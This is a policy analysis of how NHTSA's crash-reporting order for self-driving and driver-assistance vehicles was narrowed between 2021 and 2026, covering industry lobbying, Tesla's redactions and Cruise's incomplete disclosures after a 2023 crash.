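The introductions to the 2021 order and NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) both stated that finding safety defects should not wait for injuries or deaths. The 2025 introduction omits this and adds a sentence about reducing unnecessary burdens. NHTSA's legal duties had not changed, so the new wording is evidence only of a different emphasis.

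Peter Simshauser, the chief counsel who signed the 2025 version, appears in the company lists attached to the 2021 and 2023 orders as general counsel of Motional, a robotaxi developer. Another lawyer may have moved from NHTSA to a company. Jeffrey Eyres was the NHTSA lawyer whom companies could contact about the 2021 order, and the 2025 list includes a lawyer of that name at Ford. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described hiring as one channel of influence, but these names don't show that anyone changed the text to suit an employer.

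### Three crashes under the old and new texts

#### A Level 2 car that needs a tow

Suppose a driver is using GM's Super Cruise when the car drifts into a highway barrier and breaks a wheel. A truck tows the car away, but no air bag deploys and nobody is hurt. The 2021 version of the order required GM to report such a crash within a day of learning about it and send an update on day ten. From May 2023, GM had five days to report it. Since June 2025, GM has not had to report it, even if the repair costs $15,000.

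If a robotaxi did the same thing, its operator would still have five days to report it. NHTSA justifies the difference by pointing out that an ADS does all the driving. Another reason, which NHTSA doesn't give, may be that counts of tow-aways were probably incomplete. Some cars automatically notify the manufacturer when an air bag deploys, but the manufacturer will often hear about a tow only if the owner mentions it.

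Still, a car drifting into a barrier might reveal a fault in lane keeping. NHTSA says it kept the types of report that had most informed its investigations, but it gives no figure for how often tow-away reports had led to an investigation.

#### A stationary robotaxi that another car hits

A car bumps a robotaxi waiting at a red light, causing $600 of damage and no injuries. The 2021 and 2023 versions of the order required the operator to report such a crash by the 15th of the following month. The 2025 version does not, because the damage is below $1,000 and neither exception applies: the robotaxi was not the only vehicle involved and did not strike anything.

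The threshold refers simply to "the property damage", so it seems to include damage to the other car. If the bump also did $500 of damage to that car, the total would be $1,100 and the operator would have to report the crash. This makes the test harder to apply, since the operator may never see the other driver's repair bill.

Although NHTSA aimed the limit at crashes like this one, it also applies when the vehicle is moving. Suppose the robotaxi brakes hard for a plastic bag at 25 mph and the car behind runs into it, again causing $600 of damage. The operator doesn't have to report this either, although the robotaxi's braking helped cause the crash. Nor does the operator have to report the van that hits a lamp post while avoiding a swerving robotaxi, if the damage comes to $900.

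NHTSA could have avoided this by limiting the exemption to vehicles that had been stopped for, say, five seconds. That would still have removed most of the reports NHTSA considered useless, but kept those about hard braking like Cruise's.

NHTSA accepts that an automated vehicle can contribute to a crash even while stationary. It points out that companies must still report the more serious cases and that it also reads consumer complaints and news stories. But minor crashes, such as one causing $600 in damage, rarely make the news.

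#### A robotaxi that hits a parked car

If a robotaxi pulling out of a parking space scrapes the car in front and causes $300 of damage, the operator must report the crash by the 15th of the following month. Both earlier versions of the order also required a report. The damage is below the $1,000 threshold, but striking another vehicle is one of the exceptions to that threshold.

The order therefore requires a report of a $300 scrape but not of a $900 rear-end collision. That difference is reasonable if the robotaxi clearly caused the scrape and clearly did not cause the collision, but who struck whom is only a rough guide to whose driving was at fault.

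### Duplicate and nil reports

Several companies can be responsible for the same car. Many of Waymo's robotaxis are Jaguars, so both Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover are on NHTSA's list. Before June 2025, each company that knew about a crash had to report it separately. Now one report is enough unless another company has materially different information. NHTSA found that duplicates rarely helped an investigation and sometimes caused confusion when it wasn't clear that two reports described the same crash. Duplicates offered some check on the first company's account, but losing that check probably matters little.

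The case for dropping nil reports is less clear. Every company on the list used to have to file a report every month, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report. This was pointless for a supplier with no cars on the road. But a nil report is a formal statement to a regulator that can fine a company for lying. If a company now files nothing in March, NHTSA can't tell whether it had no crashes or forgot to report them. NHTSA says it looks for missing reports by checking police reports, news stories and complaints. It could have kept the nil report requirement only for companies that operate robotaxis.

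### How many reports did the public lose?

NHTSA's 2026 notices give no estimate of how many crashes the new criteria exclude, and no one can calculate it from the published totals. Companies reported more than twice as many self-driving car crashes in the year to June 2026 as in an average year of Wiacek's earlier data. Robotaxi fleets grew quickly over the same period and would have produced more reports under any rule, so the total could rise even if the new criteria excluded crashes.

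The $1,000 threshold could remove many reports, since the vehicle was stopped in most of the ADS crashes that Wiacek studied. The number removed depends on what share of those crashes caused little damage, which is unknown.

A better method would be to count how many reports from before June 2025, which NHTSA still publishes in an archive, would be excluded under the new text. This should be fairly easy for Level 2 crashes in which a tow was the only trigger, but harder for the damage threshold, because someone would have to estimate repair costs from the descriptions. The next step would be to check how many of the excluded reports had contributed to an investigation or recall. NHTSA is in the best position to do this, and the results would be much stronger evidence for or against its changes than its general statement that reports of minor crashes are less likely to be useful.

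### How much work did the changes save?

NHTSA estimates that companies will spend a total of 19,208 hours a year on the current order, down from 31,319 under the previous version. For the new estimate, the agency assumes that each report takes about two hours, with one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer systems manager.

| Type of report | Reports a year | Hours a year |
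|---|---|---|
| Level 2, within five days | 3,704 | 7,396 |
| Level 2, updates | 333 | 688 |
| ADS, within five days | 2,810 | 5,628 |
| ADS, updates | 112 | 268 |
| ADS, monthly | 2,615 | 5,226 |
| Setting up new accounts | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 9,574 | 19,208 |

NHTSA attributes 5,639 hours of the 12,111-hour reduction, or 47%, to types of paperwork that it abolished. It doesn't itemise them, but they probably include the nil reports and the day-ten updates.

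The other 6,472 hours come from the types of report that are still required. Some of this is a real saving because fewer crashes are now reportable, and the rest comes from new assumptions about how many reports companies will file and how long each one takes. NHTSA doesn't separate the two. It assumes, for example, that companies work faster now that most have "more than five years of experience", although the order was not yet five years old. Savings from experience would have happened without the amendment, so the full 12,111 hours shouldn't be attributed to it.

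The estimates also have some errors or inconsistencies:

- NHTSA gives the reduction as 12,111 hours in one part of its submission to OMB and 30,220.5 hours in another. The second figure is almost as large as the whole of the previous burden.
- The wording that NHTSA planned to print on the form tells companies that it takes about 30 minutes to complete, a quarter of the time in the estimate.
- NHTSA expects 5,425 ADS crash reports a year, nearly six times the 927 crashes that companies reported in the year to June 2026. This could turn out to be right if fleets grow as fast as companies plan, but it makes the current burden look much larger than it is.

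The savings are small in dollar terms. NHTSA values an hour of this work at $126.29, slightly more than the $120 that Auto Innovators called realistic in 2021. At that rate, the 12,111 hours saved are worth about $1.5 million a year, or roughly $14,000 for each of the 110 companies that NHTSA expects to be on the list. The estimate doesn't include the cost of keeping staff on call for reports due within one day, which may have bothered companies more than the hours did.

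NHTSA expects to spend 6,582 hours a year screening the reports, about the work of three full-time analysts. It allows 15 minutes each for three-quarters of the reports and two hours each for the rest. This workload gave NHTSA its own reason to want fewer reports about minor crashes, regardless of what companies thought.

### Did the order lapse in 2026?

OMB's approval of the General Order's reports almost certainly lapsed, though the order itself did not. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs this approval to collect the same kind of information from many companies. OMB approved the reports on March 6, 2023, for three years.

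To renew the approval, NHTSA had to invite comments for 60 days and then for another 30. It published the first notice on March 4, 2026, two days before the three-year approval was due to expire, so it could not finish in time. In that notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA asked to extend a "currently approved" collection. In the second notice, on May 26, it asked for the "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" one. This change strongly suggests that the approval ran out between the two notices, although NHTSA still called the request an extension in its submission to OMB.

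This matters because the Act lets people ignore a collection that lacks a valid approval without being penalised, as the statement NHTSA drafted for its form makes clear. A company that failed to report a crash during the gap would therefore have had a good defence against a fine, even though the order was still in force. It might still have lost, since NHTSA could have argued that its power to demand reports comes directly from a statute.

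Companies do not seem to have stopped reporting. NHTSA's public files run to May 15, 2026, and EVwire's tally shows that Waymo filed reports for June. A less careful company could still have skipped some reports during the gap.

NHTSA appears to have sent its request to OMB in early June 2026, and the public could comment until about June 25. It is unclear what OMB decided.

There is no sign that any company caused the lapse, though a lapse like this would help companies that wanted to avoid reporting. NHTSA was asking to keep the order for another three years, and most of the 14 comments on its first notice supported this. The most likely explanation is that the agency started the paperwork too late.

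## What did companies ask federal regulators for, and what did they get?

Companies soon began asking NHTSA to narrow the General Order. On July 6, 2021, a week after the agency issued it, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation sent a letter with 37 questions. That autumn NHTSA invited comments on the order's paperwork requirements and received 14. In its reply that December, NHTSA noted that safety and consumer groups were mostly supportive and industry was mostly critical.

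### The campaign against the new order

Companies complained mainly about burden and missing context. NHTSA had assumed that a one-day report took two hours to prepare and the update on day ten took one. The Alliance said its members needed about eight hours for the first report, because several people had to review it, and another 20 for the update. It also pointed out that a single crash could produce four reports if the carmaker had bought the camera, radar and processors from three suppliers.

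The Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets made the complaint about context most prominently. It had opposed GM's state bills in 2017, but by January 2022 its members included GM and Cruise as well as Waymo, Ford and Uber. Its general counsel, Ariel Wolf, said the industry's safety work risked being "drowned out by misinformation, inflation or dubious data without context", according to The Star's *Autonomous car developers lobby to defang US safety data regulations*.

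Wolf had a point, since a company can have a high crash total simply because its cars drive a lot. NHTSA could have fixed this by publishing more data, such as each fleet's mileage, but some industry groups asked it to limit what it released. The Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), a trade group, wanted NHTSA to let companies mark crashes as not preventable and to leave those crashes out of its public totals. The Alliance asked NHTSA not to release any company's reports until it had narrowed the definition of "notice", which determines when a company counts as knowing about a crash.

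Safety groups answered that "more information, not less" was essential for tracking whether automated vehicles reduced crashes and protecting the public from "half-baked technology". They had the better argument, because under AUVSI's proposal each company would have judged its own vehicles' driving, and the public would have seen only the crashes for which the company accepted some blame.

NHTSA made few concessions in December 2021. It agreed to label injuries on the form as "alleged", as the Coalition had asked. It also decided to allow five days instead of one to report crashes that involved only an air bag or a tow-away. It estimated that these crashes accounted for 92% of the reports then due within a day. It refused to narrow the definition of "notice", set a minimum for property damage or drop the monthly reports required from companies with nothing to report. It also refused a request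 from Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, to shorten the engagement window from 30 seconds to five.

NHTSA reversed several of these refusals in April 2025, when it introduced the $1,000 threshold, stopped requiring reports from companies that had no crashes to report, and gave companies five days to report every serious crash. Experience may explain some of the change, since the agency had five months of reports in 2021 and nearly four years of them by 2025.

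But experience doesn't answer NHTSA's earlier objection to a damage threshold, which was that it would save little work, because companies would have to estimate repair costs, and would treat them unequally. A large carmaker might fix a dented door in its own workshop for $900, while a start-up might pay a garage $1,300 for the same repair. If another car had caused the dent, only the start-up would now have to report the crash. The 2025 wording makes the estimate easier, since a company only has to judge what damage it can reasonably expect, but the threshold still treats companies unequally.

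### Tesla and the transition document

In December 2024, Reuters (2024) reported on a document it had seen in which a team working for President-elect Donald Trump recommended ending the crash-reporting requirement. The team, which was assigned to produce a 100-day strategy for automotive policy, described the requirement as a mandate for "excessive" data collection.

Tesla stood to gain more than any other company. It had reported more than 1,500 crashes, most of the total, and 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported up to mid-October. The data had led NHTSA to open three investigations of Tesla. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump, who then named him co-leader of a new Department of Government Efficiency, which was to recommend cuts to federal staff, spending and regulation. In October, Musk had told investors he would use such a position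 to push for federal approval of autonomous vehicles in place of differing state laws.

Musk and Tesla did not respond to Reuters. Jason Miller, a senior adviser to the transition, said the recommendations came from "outsiders who have no role in charting administration policy". Reuters could not determine whether Musk had any part in them.

Two people familiar with Tesla executives' thinking said the company despised the crash-reporting requirement because it believed NHTSA presented the data in a way that misled consumers. One of them said executives had discussed with Musk the need to push for the requirement's removal and had concluded that this would take a change of administration. Even if accurate, these accounts don't show that anyone at Tesla influenced the transition team.

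Rohan Patel, a former vice president of policy at Tesla, made the company's case in NPR's *Safety advocates fear Tesla will face less accountability for car crashes* (2025). He said that "erroneous data that lacks context" was confusing the public, and that Tesla's rate of such incidents was low. Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who had watched Google help draft Nevada's rules, told Reuters that Tesla collects crash data in real time and probably reports a far greater share of its crashes than other carmakers. Tesla also has more cars with these systems on the road, and their drivers use them more.

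So Tesla was probably right that the totals made it look worse than its competitors. But the obvious remedy is to get the other carmakers to report more of their crashes. Ending the requirement would have made the comparison impossible and removed evidence that NHTSA was using. The agency told Reuters that the reports had influenced ten investigations and nine recalls. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who had advised NHTSA, told NPR that when she studied the data there she saw "crash after crash after crash, predominantly Teslas". The reports helped the agency build its case for the 2023 recall of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

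### What the April 2025 amendment gave Tesla

The new administration kept the crash reporting order but changed it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the changes would "slash red tape" and move the country toward a single national standard, as Hawkins (2025) reported in *Tesla won't have to report as many Level 2 crashes after Trump's rule change*.

Tesla benefited most when NHTSA stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes that had been reportable only because a vehicle was towed away. Tesla had filed 2,030 (86%) of the 2,359 Level 2 reports since 2021. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, searched NHTSA's data and found that 240 of Tesla's reports (about 12%) would no longer have been required.

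NHTSA gave a lower figure, telling the Associated Press that 8% of all reported crashes had been Level 2 tow-aways with no other reporting trigger, according to AP's *Tesla Could Benefit the Most From New NHTSA Rules*. If the agency meant 8% of the 2,359 Level 2 crashes, that would be about 190, fewer than Advocates found for Tesla alone, but it may have been counting a different set of crashes. AP also found that the tow-away column was mostly blank, so neither figure is reliable.

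Tesla also got the longer deadline it had requested in 2021, and it no longer has to file nil reports or day-ten updates. Other companies got all of these changes too.

Tesla did not get what its executives reportedly wanted. It still has to report its more serious Level 2 crashes, like the one near Seattle in April 2024, when a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) ran over and killed a motorcyclist. Removing the 240 reports would have left Tesla with 1,790, still far more than all other carmakers combined. The amendment therefore did little about Tesla's complaint that the totals made it look bad.

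NHTSA also continued to enforce the order against Tesla. In an October 2025 letter, it told the company it had opened an audit after finding that Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened (NHTSA, 2025).

The amendment is closer to the trade associations' 2021 requests than to the transition team's recommendation. The Alliance, which represents most major carmakers but not Tesla, had asked for a single five-day report and an end to duplicates. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports welcomed NHTSA's decision to keep the order but criticized the agency for exempting some crashes and doing little about companies that underreport.

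### What carmakers asked for in 2026

The 14 comments on NHTSA's March 2026 notice came from 11 people and organizations, because one man sent four. No carmaker or robotaxi company commented under its own name. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), speaking for the industry, objected to continuing the crash reporting order in its current form. It asked for four changes if the order did continue, and NHTSA refused all of them.

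The largest request was to end all Level 2 reporting. The Alliance argued that the driver of a Level 2 car remains in control, and that NHTSA would still learn about problems from owners' complaints and the early warning reports that manufacturers already file. It also argued, fairly, that the order would soon cover most new cars, since some Level 2 systems were available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year. The Alliance thought a requirement that broad should come from a full rulemaking.

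NHTSA replied that Level 2 reports had informed many investigations and that the technology was still changing. The Alliance's alternative sources are poor substitutes. NHTSA pointed out in 2021 that early warning reports contain no specific information about Level 2 systems and often arrive many months after a crash. The argument for a rulemaking is stronger, and NHTSA is planning one.

The Alliance also asked NHTSA to exclude minor property damage from the definition of a crash, and to stop requiring reports of self-driving car crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage. Companies must currently report a robotaxi scraping a parked car, whatever the damage costs. The Alliance argued that sensors are expensive, so even a small bump could easily cause more than $1,000 of damage. This supports a higher threshold, but the Alliance did not request one. NHTSA said it wanted a broad and objective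 definition that left companies few judgment calls.

The third change companies requested was a five-second engagement window, to match a United Nations regulation. NHTSA repeated its reasons for the 30-second window and added that changing it would make trends harder to compare. But it invited more research on the window for its rulemaking, so companies may still get a shorter one.

The Alliance asked for five business days to report a serious crash instead of five calendar days. A company that learned of a crash on a Thursday would have had until the following Thursday instead of Tuesday. NHTSA answered that companies could file before a weekend and correct the report later, and that it had already abolished the one-day deadline.

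The Alliance supported these requests by arguing that NHTSA still underestimated the work, because its members have to check every crash they hear about, including those that turn out not to be reportable. To indicate the volume, it said manufacturers had sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims a year under the early warning rules. If ruling out each claim took ten minutes, that would add 3,000 hours to NHTSA's estimate of 19,208.

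The total cost would be modest for such a large industry even if each report took eight hours, as the Alliance said of one-day reports in 2021, instead of NHTSA's two. At the agency's labor rate, the 9,574 reports it expects each year would then cost about $9.7 million across all the companies on the list.

### What other commenters asked for

Most of the other commenters wanted NHTSA to keep the order and collect more or better information. They disagreed about minor crashes.

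IIHS (2026), the insurers' research institute, partly supported the industry's position on crash reporting. While preparing a study comparing Level 4 vehicles with human drivers, it excluded 25% of the crash records because they involved manual driving, happened off public roads or were not crashes at all. It then excluded 78% of the rest because they were less severe than the crashes people usually report to the police. That left about one record in six. IIHS suggested matching the main reporting criteria to police-reported crashes, with a simpler procedure for minor crashes if NHTSA wanted those reports to help find defects.

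State officials thought even minor crashes could reveal safety problems. The Virginia Department of Transportation (2026) cited a 2021 study which found that automated vehicles were hit from behind at five times the national average rate, so low-speed rear-end crashes might be an early sign of bad braking. AAMVA (2026), the association of state motor vehicle administrators, added that a pattern of robotaxis failing to avoid collisions that others started could reveal a defect.

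AAMVA misread the order in places. It treated a tow-away as a new trigger for self-driving cars, though the 2021 version had included it, and it thought a minor crash had to meet both the damage test and the test of who struck whom to be reportable. But its main objection holds for crashes with less than $1,000 in damage in which another vehicle hits the robotaxi. AAMVA also thought that ending nil reports and duplicates would reduce safety little, and this is useful support for those changes because AAMVA has no reports to file.

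NHTSA replied to the states that reports of "fender bender" incidents were less likely to contain anything it could act on. IIHS proposed a short form for minor crashes, which would have addressed much of the concern on both sides, but NHTSA said it would leave the order unchanged.

#### Mileage

Virginia and IIHS both asked for mileage data. Virginia limited its request to commercial fleets, whose operators already track mileage, and excluded privately owned Level 2 cars.

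NHTSA answered that the order is an early-warning tool for finding defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. It said that collecting mileage would change the program's focus and add work, and that it could ask for mileage during an investigation. This answer is weak because NHTSA has to decide which fleets to investigate before it can ask for mileage that way. Ten hard-braking crashes might be alarming in a fleet that has driven 100,000 miles but unremarkable in one that has driven 50 million.

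The refusal also left unresolved the industry's complaint that the data lacked context. In its 2026 comment, the Alliance argued that the data had limited use because it did not account for miles traveled, but none of the Alliance's four requests was for mileage reporting.

#### Crashes that companies never hear about

Consumer Reports (2026) objected that a manufacturer has to report only the crashes it learns about. It cited an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, into two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not set up this data collection to transmit information about crashes. Ford learned of a death in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of a crash in Philadelphia when the investigators contacted the company a month later.

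Consumer Reports wanted manufacturers to be required to look for crashes if they had the technical ability to receive data from their cars. This would also have partly addressed Tesla's complaint, since competitors would have had to report more of their own crashes. NHTSA kept its definition, noting that it covers information from any source. That doesn't solve the problem, because Ford had no information at all for two weeks.

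#### Verification, redactions and small companies

Two little-known organizations, Robo Shepherd and The Box Commons, were among those that wanted independent verification of companies' reports. NHTSA said this would delay the reports and add work. Auditing a sample of reports after companies file them could avoid the delay.

Consumer Reports and IIHS asked for fewer redactions, and Virginia asked NHTSA to give states the full reports. NHTSA said federal law prevents it from releasing confidential information, even to states, but that it would keep reviewing what it could publish.

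The Texas Department of Transportation (2026) supported the order but thought NHTSA's estimate of two hours per report might be too low for small or new companies, which have fewer engineers and lawyers to share the work. A reporting rule can favor large firms in this way without anyone intending it. NHTSA defended its estimate as an average for the industry. Texas also suggested concentrating on the most serious events, including those that block emergency vehicles or trains.

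In 2026, NHTSA rejected requests from both the industry and its critics, but this isn't strong evidence of the agency's independence. It had already made the changes that mattered most to companies a year earlier, and it said it did not intend to alter the scope of its crash reporting order while renewing the paperwork. The planned rulemaking will be a better test of that independence.

### Requests and outcomes, 2021 to 2026

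| Year | Request | Who asked | Outcome | NHTSA's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Narrow the definition of "notice" | Auto Innovators, the Self-Driving Coalition, Aurora and others | Refused | News stories are useful leads, and waiting for verification causes delay |
| 2021 | Set a minimum for property damage | The same groups | Refused, then partly granted in 2025 | 2021: it would save little work. Later: minor crashes are less useful |
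| 2021 | Replace the one-day deadline | Auto Innovators, Tesla, the Coalition and others | Partly granted in 2021, fully in 2025 | 2021: serious crashes need a fast response. Later: the deadline was a burden |
| 2021 | Cut the engagement window to 5 seconds | Aurora | Refused | It could hide defects and would save little work |
| 2021 | End nil reports | AUVSI, the Coalition and a suppliers' association | Refused, then granted in 2025 | 2021: they show who is complying. Later: they are unnecessary |
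| 2021 | Require one report per crash | Auto Innovators | Mostly granted in 2025 | Duplicates rarely helped |
| 2021 | Leave "not preventable" crashes out of public totals | AUVSI | Refused | Contrary to the order's purpose |
| 2021 | Label injuries as "alleged" | The Coalition | Granted | The information is unverified |
| 2024 | End the order | Trump transition team | Not adopted | The reports help it find defects |
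| 2026 | End Level 2 reporting | Alliance for Automotive Innovation | Refused | The reports have informed numerous investigations |
| 2026 | Exclude minor damage | The Alliance | Refused | The definition should be broad and objective |
| 2026 | Cut the engagement window to 5 seconds | The Alliance | Refused for now | Handing over control takes time, and trends should stay comparable |
| 2026 | Allow five business days | The Alliance | Refused | Companies can file early and update later |
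| 2026 | Collect mileage | IIHS, Virginia Department of Transportation | Refused | The order is for finding defects, not comparing fleets |
| 2026 | Restore reports of minor crashes | Virginia, AAMVA | Refused | They rarely lead to action |
| 2026 | Collect near misses | Not specified | Refused | More work for companies |
| 2026 | Make manufacturers look for crashes | Consumer Reports | Refused | "Notice" already covers any source |
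| 2026 | Verify reports independently | Robo Shepherd, The Box Commons | Refused | Delay and extra work |
| 2026 | Reduce redactions | Consumer Reports, IIHS | No change, under review | Federal confidentiality law |

In the table, a small change to a form counts the same as ending a whole category of reports, so the number of refusals is a poor measure of who gained most.

### Staff moves and staff cuts

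People have moved between NHTSA and the industry for years. Florida Bulldog (2016) reported that David Strickland, who once ran the agency, became counsel and spokesman for the Self-Driving Coalition. Chan Lieu, NHTSA's former director of government affairs, registered as a lobbyist for Google. Both worked at the law firm Venable. Peter Simshauser moved the other way. He had been general counsel of the robotaxi developer Motional before he signed the 2025 amendment as NHTSA's chief counsel.

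An official at Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, wrote that leaving NHTSA for industry was so common that new employees must expect a "golden parachute" from a car or technology company. A few examples can't establish how common these moves are. Some officials take jobs outside the industry. Ann Carlson, who signed the original order as chief counsel, is a law professor at UCLA. None of these moves shows why anyone made a particular decision about crash reports.

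In February 2025, shortly before it narrowed the order, NHTSA cut about 4% of its workforce, including several people in its small office for vehicle automation, according to news reports at the time. Musk had a leading role in the government-wide reduction that included these cuts, but that doesn't show that he chose which NHTSA employees to cut.

NHTSA said in 2026 that dropping minor crashes let it put its resources into more severe ones, but it has not said that it narrowed the order because of the cuts. Virginia urged the federal government to give NHTSA enough resources to analyze and investigate what it collects.

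### Did companies capture the one-day deadline?

The four-part test asks what companies requested, what text resulted, what reason the regulator gave and what safety information the change lost.

By the end of 2021, the Alliance, Tesla, the Self-Driving Coalition and others had objected to the one-day deadline. The Alliance proposed a single report after five days, with no update on day ten. Regulators eventually adopted text close to this proposal, but not until 2025 for the most serious crashes.

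In 2021, NHTSA said that a later deadline could keep it from sending a team to inspect the scene and cause it to lose evidence, and that its experience so far had confirmed this. In its 2026 supporting statement for the White House budget office, it said instead that it had often taken several days to follow up. Both could be true if the agency rarely needed to send a team at once. NHTSA could clarify this by publishing how often it sent investigators within five days of a crash, and what they found that would otherwise have disappeared.

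Regulators probably lost little information from the change. Companies still have to report the same crashes, and a few days' delay makes no difference to anyone studying the data later. Investigators could lose evidence from a fatal crash, though, because skid marks fade and a tow yard may move or dismantle the car.

NHTSA had extended a reporting deadline before. In 2015 it ordered manufacturers to report ruptured air bags within one day, then gave them five days after companies said one was impractical. Industry pressure very likely contributed to the longer deadline for self-driving cars, but the companies had a reasonable case and the public lost little, so the extension is weak evidence of capture.

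### Did companies capture the Level 2 tow-away trigger?

A request to remove the tow-away trigger is hard to find. NHTSA's replies to the 2021 comments on these reports don't mention anyone asking for its removal. Tesla's executives and the transition team reportedly wanted to end the whole requirement, and the Alliance asked to end Level 2 reporting a year after the change. A company may have asked privately for the trigger's removal, or NHTSA may have chosen it as a compromise between keeping and scrapping the order.

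The new text drops the tow-away trigger for Level 2 cars but keeps it for self-driving ones. NHTSA gave two reasons. One is that self-driving cars need more oversight, which is reasonable. The other is that the agency kept the most useful kinds of report, but outsiders can't check this without knowing how many investigations had used tow-away reports.

This change loses more information than the deadline change, because these crashes disappear from the record altogether. They are also more serious than minor scrapes. AAMVA called a tow-away a reliable sign of severity because it doesn't depend on whether anyone was in the car to be hurt. Based on the available counts, the change removes about a tenth of Level 2 reports.

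The tow-away change harmed the public record more than the longer deadline did, and Tesla gained most from it, but there is much less evidence that a company caused it. Emails or meeting records from the months before April 2025 could show whether Tesla or another carmaker asked for the change.

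## What is missing from the published crash reports?

When a Tesla robotaxi hit a fixed object in an Austin construction zone in January 2026, Tesla redacted the narrative in its crash report. The version it released in May showed that a remote operator had been driving, not the software. The safety monitor in the car had asked for help with navigation, and the operator had taken over and driven into a barricade.

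The published reports have gaps besides secrecy. Companies have filed reports late or left out important facts. The federal files don't include how far each fleet drove, and carmakers differ greatly in how many of their cars' crashes they hear about.

### What companies can keep secret

A company can claim three fields of the federal crash form as confidential business information: the narrative, the version of the driving software, and whether the car was operating within the conditions its software can handle. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, explains the agency's general procedure for confidentiality claims. The company sends the chief counsel its reasons, a certificate, and a full copy with the confidential passages in brackets. If the claim is properly filed, the agency immediately withholds those passages until the chief counsel rules on it, whether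 or not the claim is justified.

NHTSA also removes the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number. This protects people's privacy but makes it harder to match a federal report with a police report or a news story.

#### Tesla's narratives and Waymo's

Until May 2026, Tesla was the only company that redacted the narrative in every self-driving car crash report it filed, according to *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, an article by Electrek, a trade site that has often criticized Tesla over this. Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility published detailed accounts several paragraphs long. Tesla then refiled its reports on all 17 of its robotaxi crashes between July 2025 and March 2026 without the confidentiality claims.

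The narratives mostly help Tesla. In eight of the 17 crashes, another road user ran into the Tesla, which was standing still in six of them. In another eight, the Tesla hit something stationary, such as a parked tow truck or a metal chain at the entrance to a parking lot. The remaining crash involved a dog, which ran off.

Only the narratives showed that remote operators were driving in two of the crashes into stationary objects. In July 2026 Electrek (2026) reported a third such crash, in Houston. Tesla's report on that crash was the first of its 22 to list a remote operator as the driver. The others had left that field blank or listed somebody in the car. Without the narratives, a researcher would probably have blamed the software for the two earlier crashes. A remote operator who drives into a fence may need better training or a better video link, and new driving software would not help.

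Tesla's new openness may not extend to its driver-assistance systems. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) still described the federal records as redacted in November 2026.

#### California's reports and Waymo's lawsuit

The California DMV at first kept companies' crash reports confidential, but it released them in June 2015 and has published such reports since.

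Waymo publishes its crash narratives but has fought to keep other documents secret. In 2022 it went to court over its application for a permit to deploy driverless cars in California. Someone had asked the California DMV for the application, including Waymo's answers to the DMV's follow-up questions. The DMV let Waymo black out whatever it considered a trade secret, and even some of the DMV's questions were blacked out in the released copy, according to GovTech. When the requester objected, the DMV advised Waymo to seek an injunction, according to Engadget's *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret*.

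Waymo sued the DMV on January 21, 2022. The Sacramento County Superior Court considered a preliminary injunction on February 22, according to its tentative ruling in *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022). The judge sided with Waymo, saying it had explained in detail why each redaction was necessary. A key factor seems to have been that the person who requested the documents never tried to join the case, according to Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022). The ruling is therefore weak evidence that the redactions would have survived a real challenge.

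#### Is the secrecy justified?

Tesla argued that publishing its crash data would harm it financially, because competitors could use the data to judge its progress. This argument is partly convincing for the software version, since a rival could work out how often Tesla updates its software and which updates cause problems. But withholding the version also prevents researchers from checking whether an update fixed a fault.

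The argument for confidentiality is much weaker for the narratives. Tesla's contain almost nothing about how its software works, and a bystander could have written most of them. Waymo published its narratives and still became the country's largest robotaxi operator. California's decision to publish crash reports doesn't seem to have deterred companies either, since the number with testing permits later reached 58, according to the California State Assembly. If a narrative mentioned a trade secret, such as an unreleased sensor, the company could redact those words and publish the rest.

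The remote operators are a harder case. Tesla had a commercial reason to hide that it relied on them and that two of them had crashed its cars. But a passenger deciding whether to ride in one of those cars would want to know both facts. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". That seems right, as long as the details include who or what was driving.

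### What Cruise left out

A company can also hide a great deal without redacting anything. Cruise did this after its crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023.

At about 9:29 p.m., a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the light at Fifth and Market Streets. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped with her underneath. Its software did not detect her there, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later paid her $8 million, according to SFist (2024).

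The fullest account of what Cruise knew is the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors.

At first, Cruise's managers focused on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the initial collision. Shortly after midnight, the press team drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, which the team believed at the time. At 3:45 a.m. a director told colleagues in a group chat that the car had moved again and dragged her. More than 100 employees, including some who briefed regulators later that day, knew this before Cruise met the regulators.

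| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | A spoken summary that left out the dragging, and a video that did not play to the end. Cruise sent the full video a few hours later |
| California DMV | A video, though the two sides dispute which part the DMV saw. Cruise did not mention the dragging |
| CPUC | Cruise employees say they offered to show the full video and the CPUC declined |
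| San Francisco's police, fire and transportation agencies | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging |
| Journalists | A video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman |

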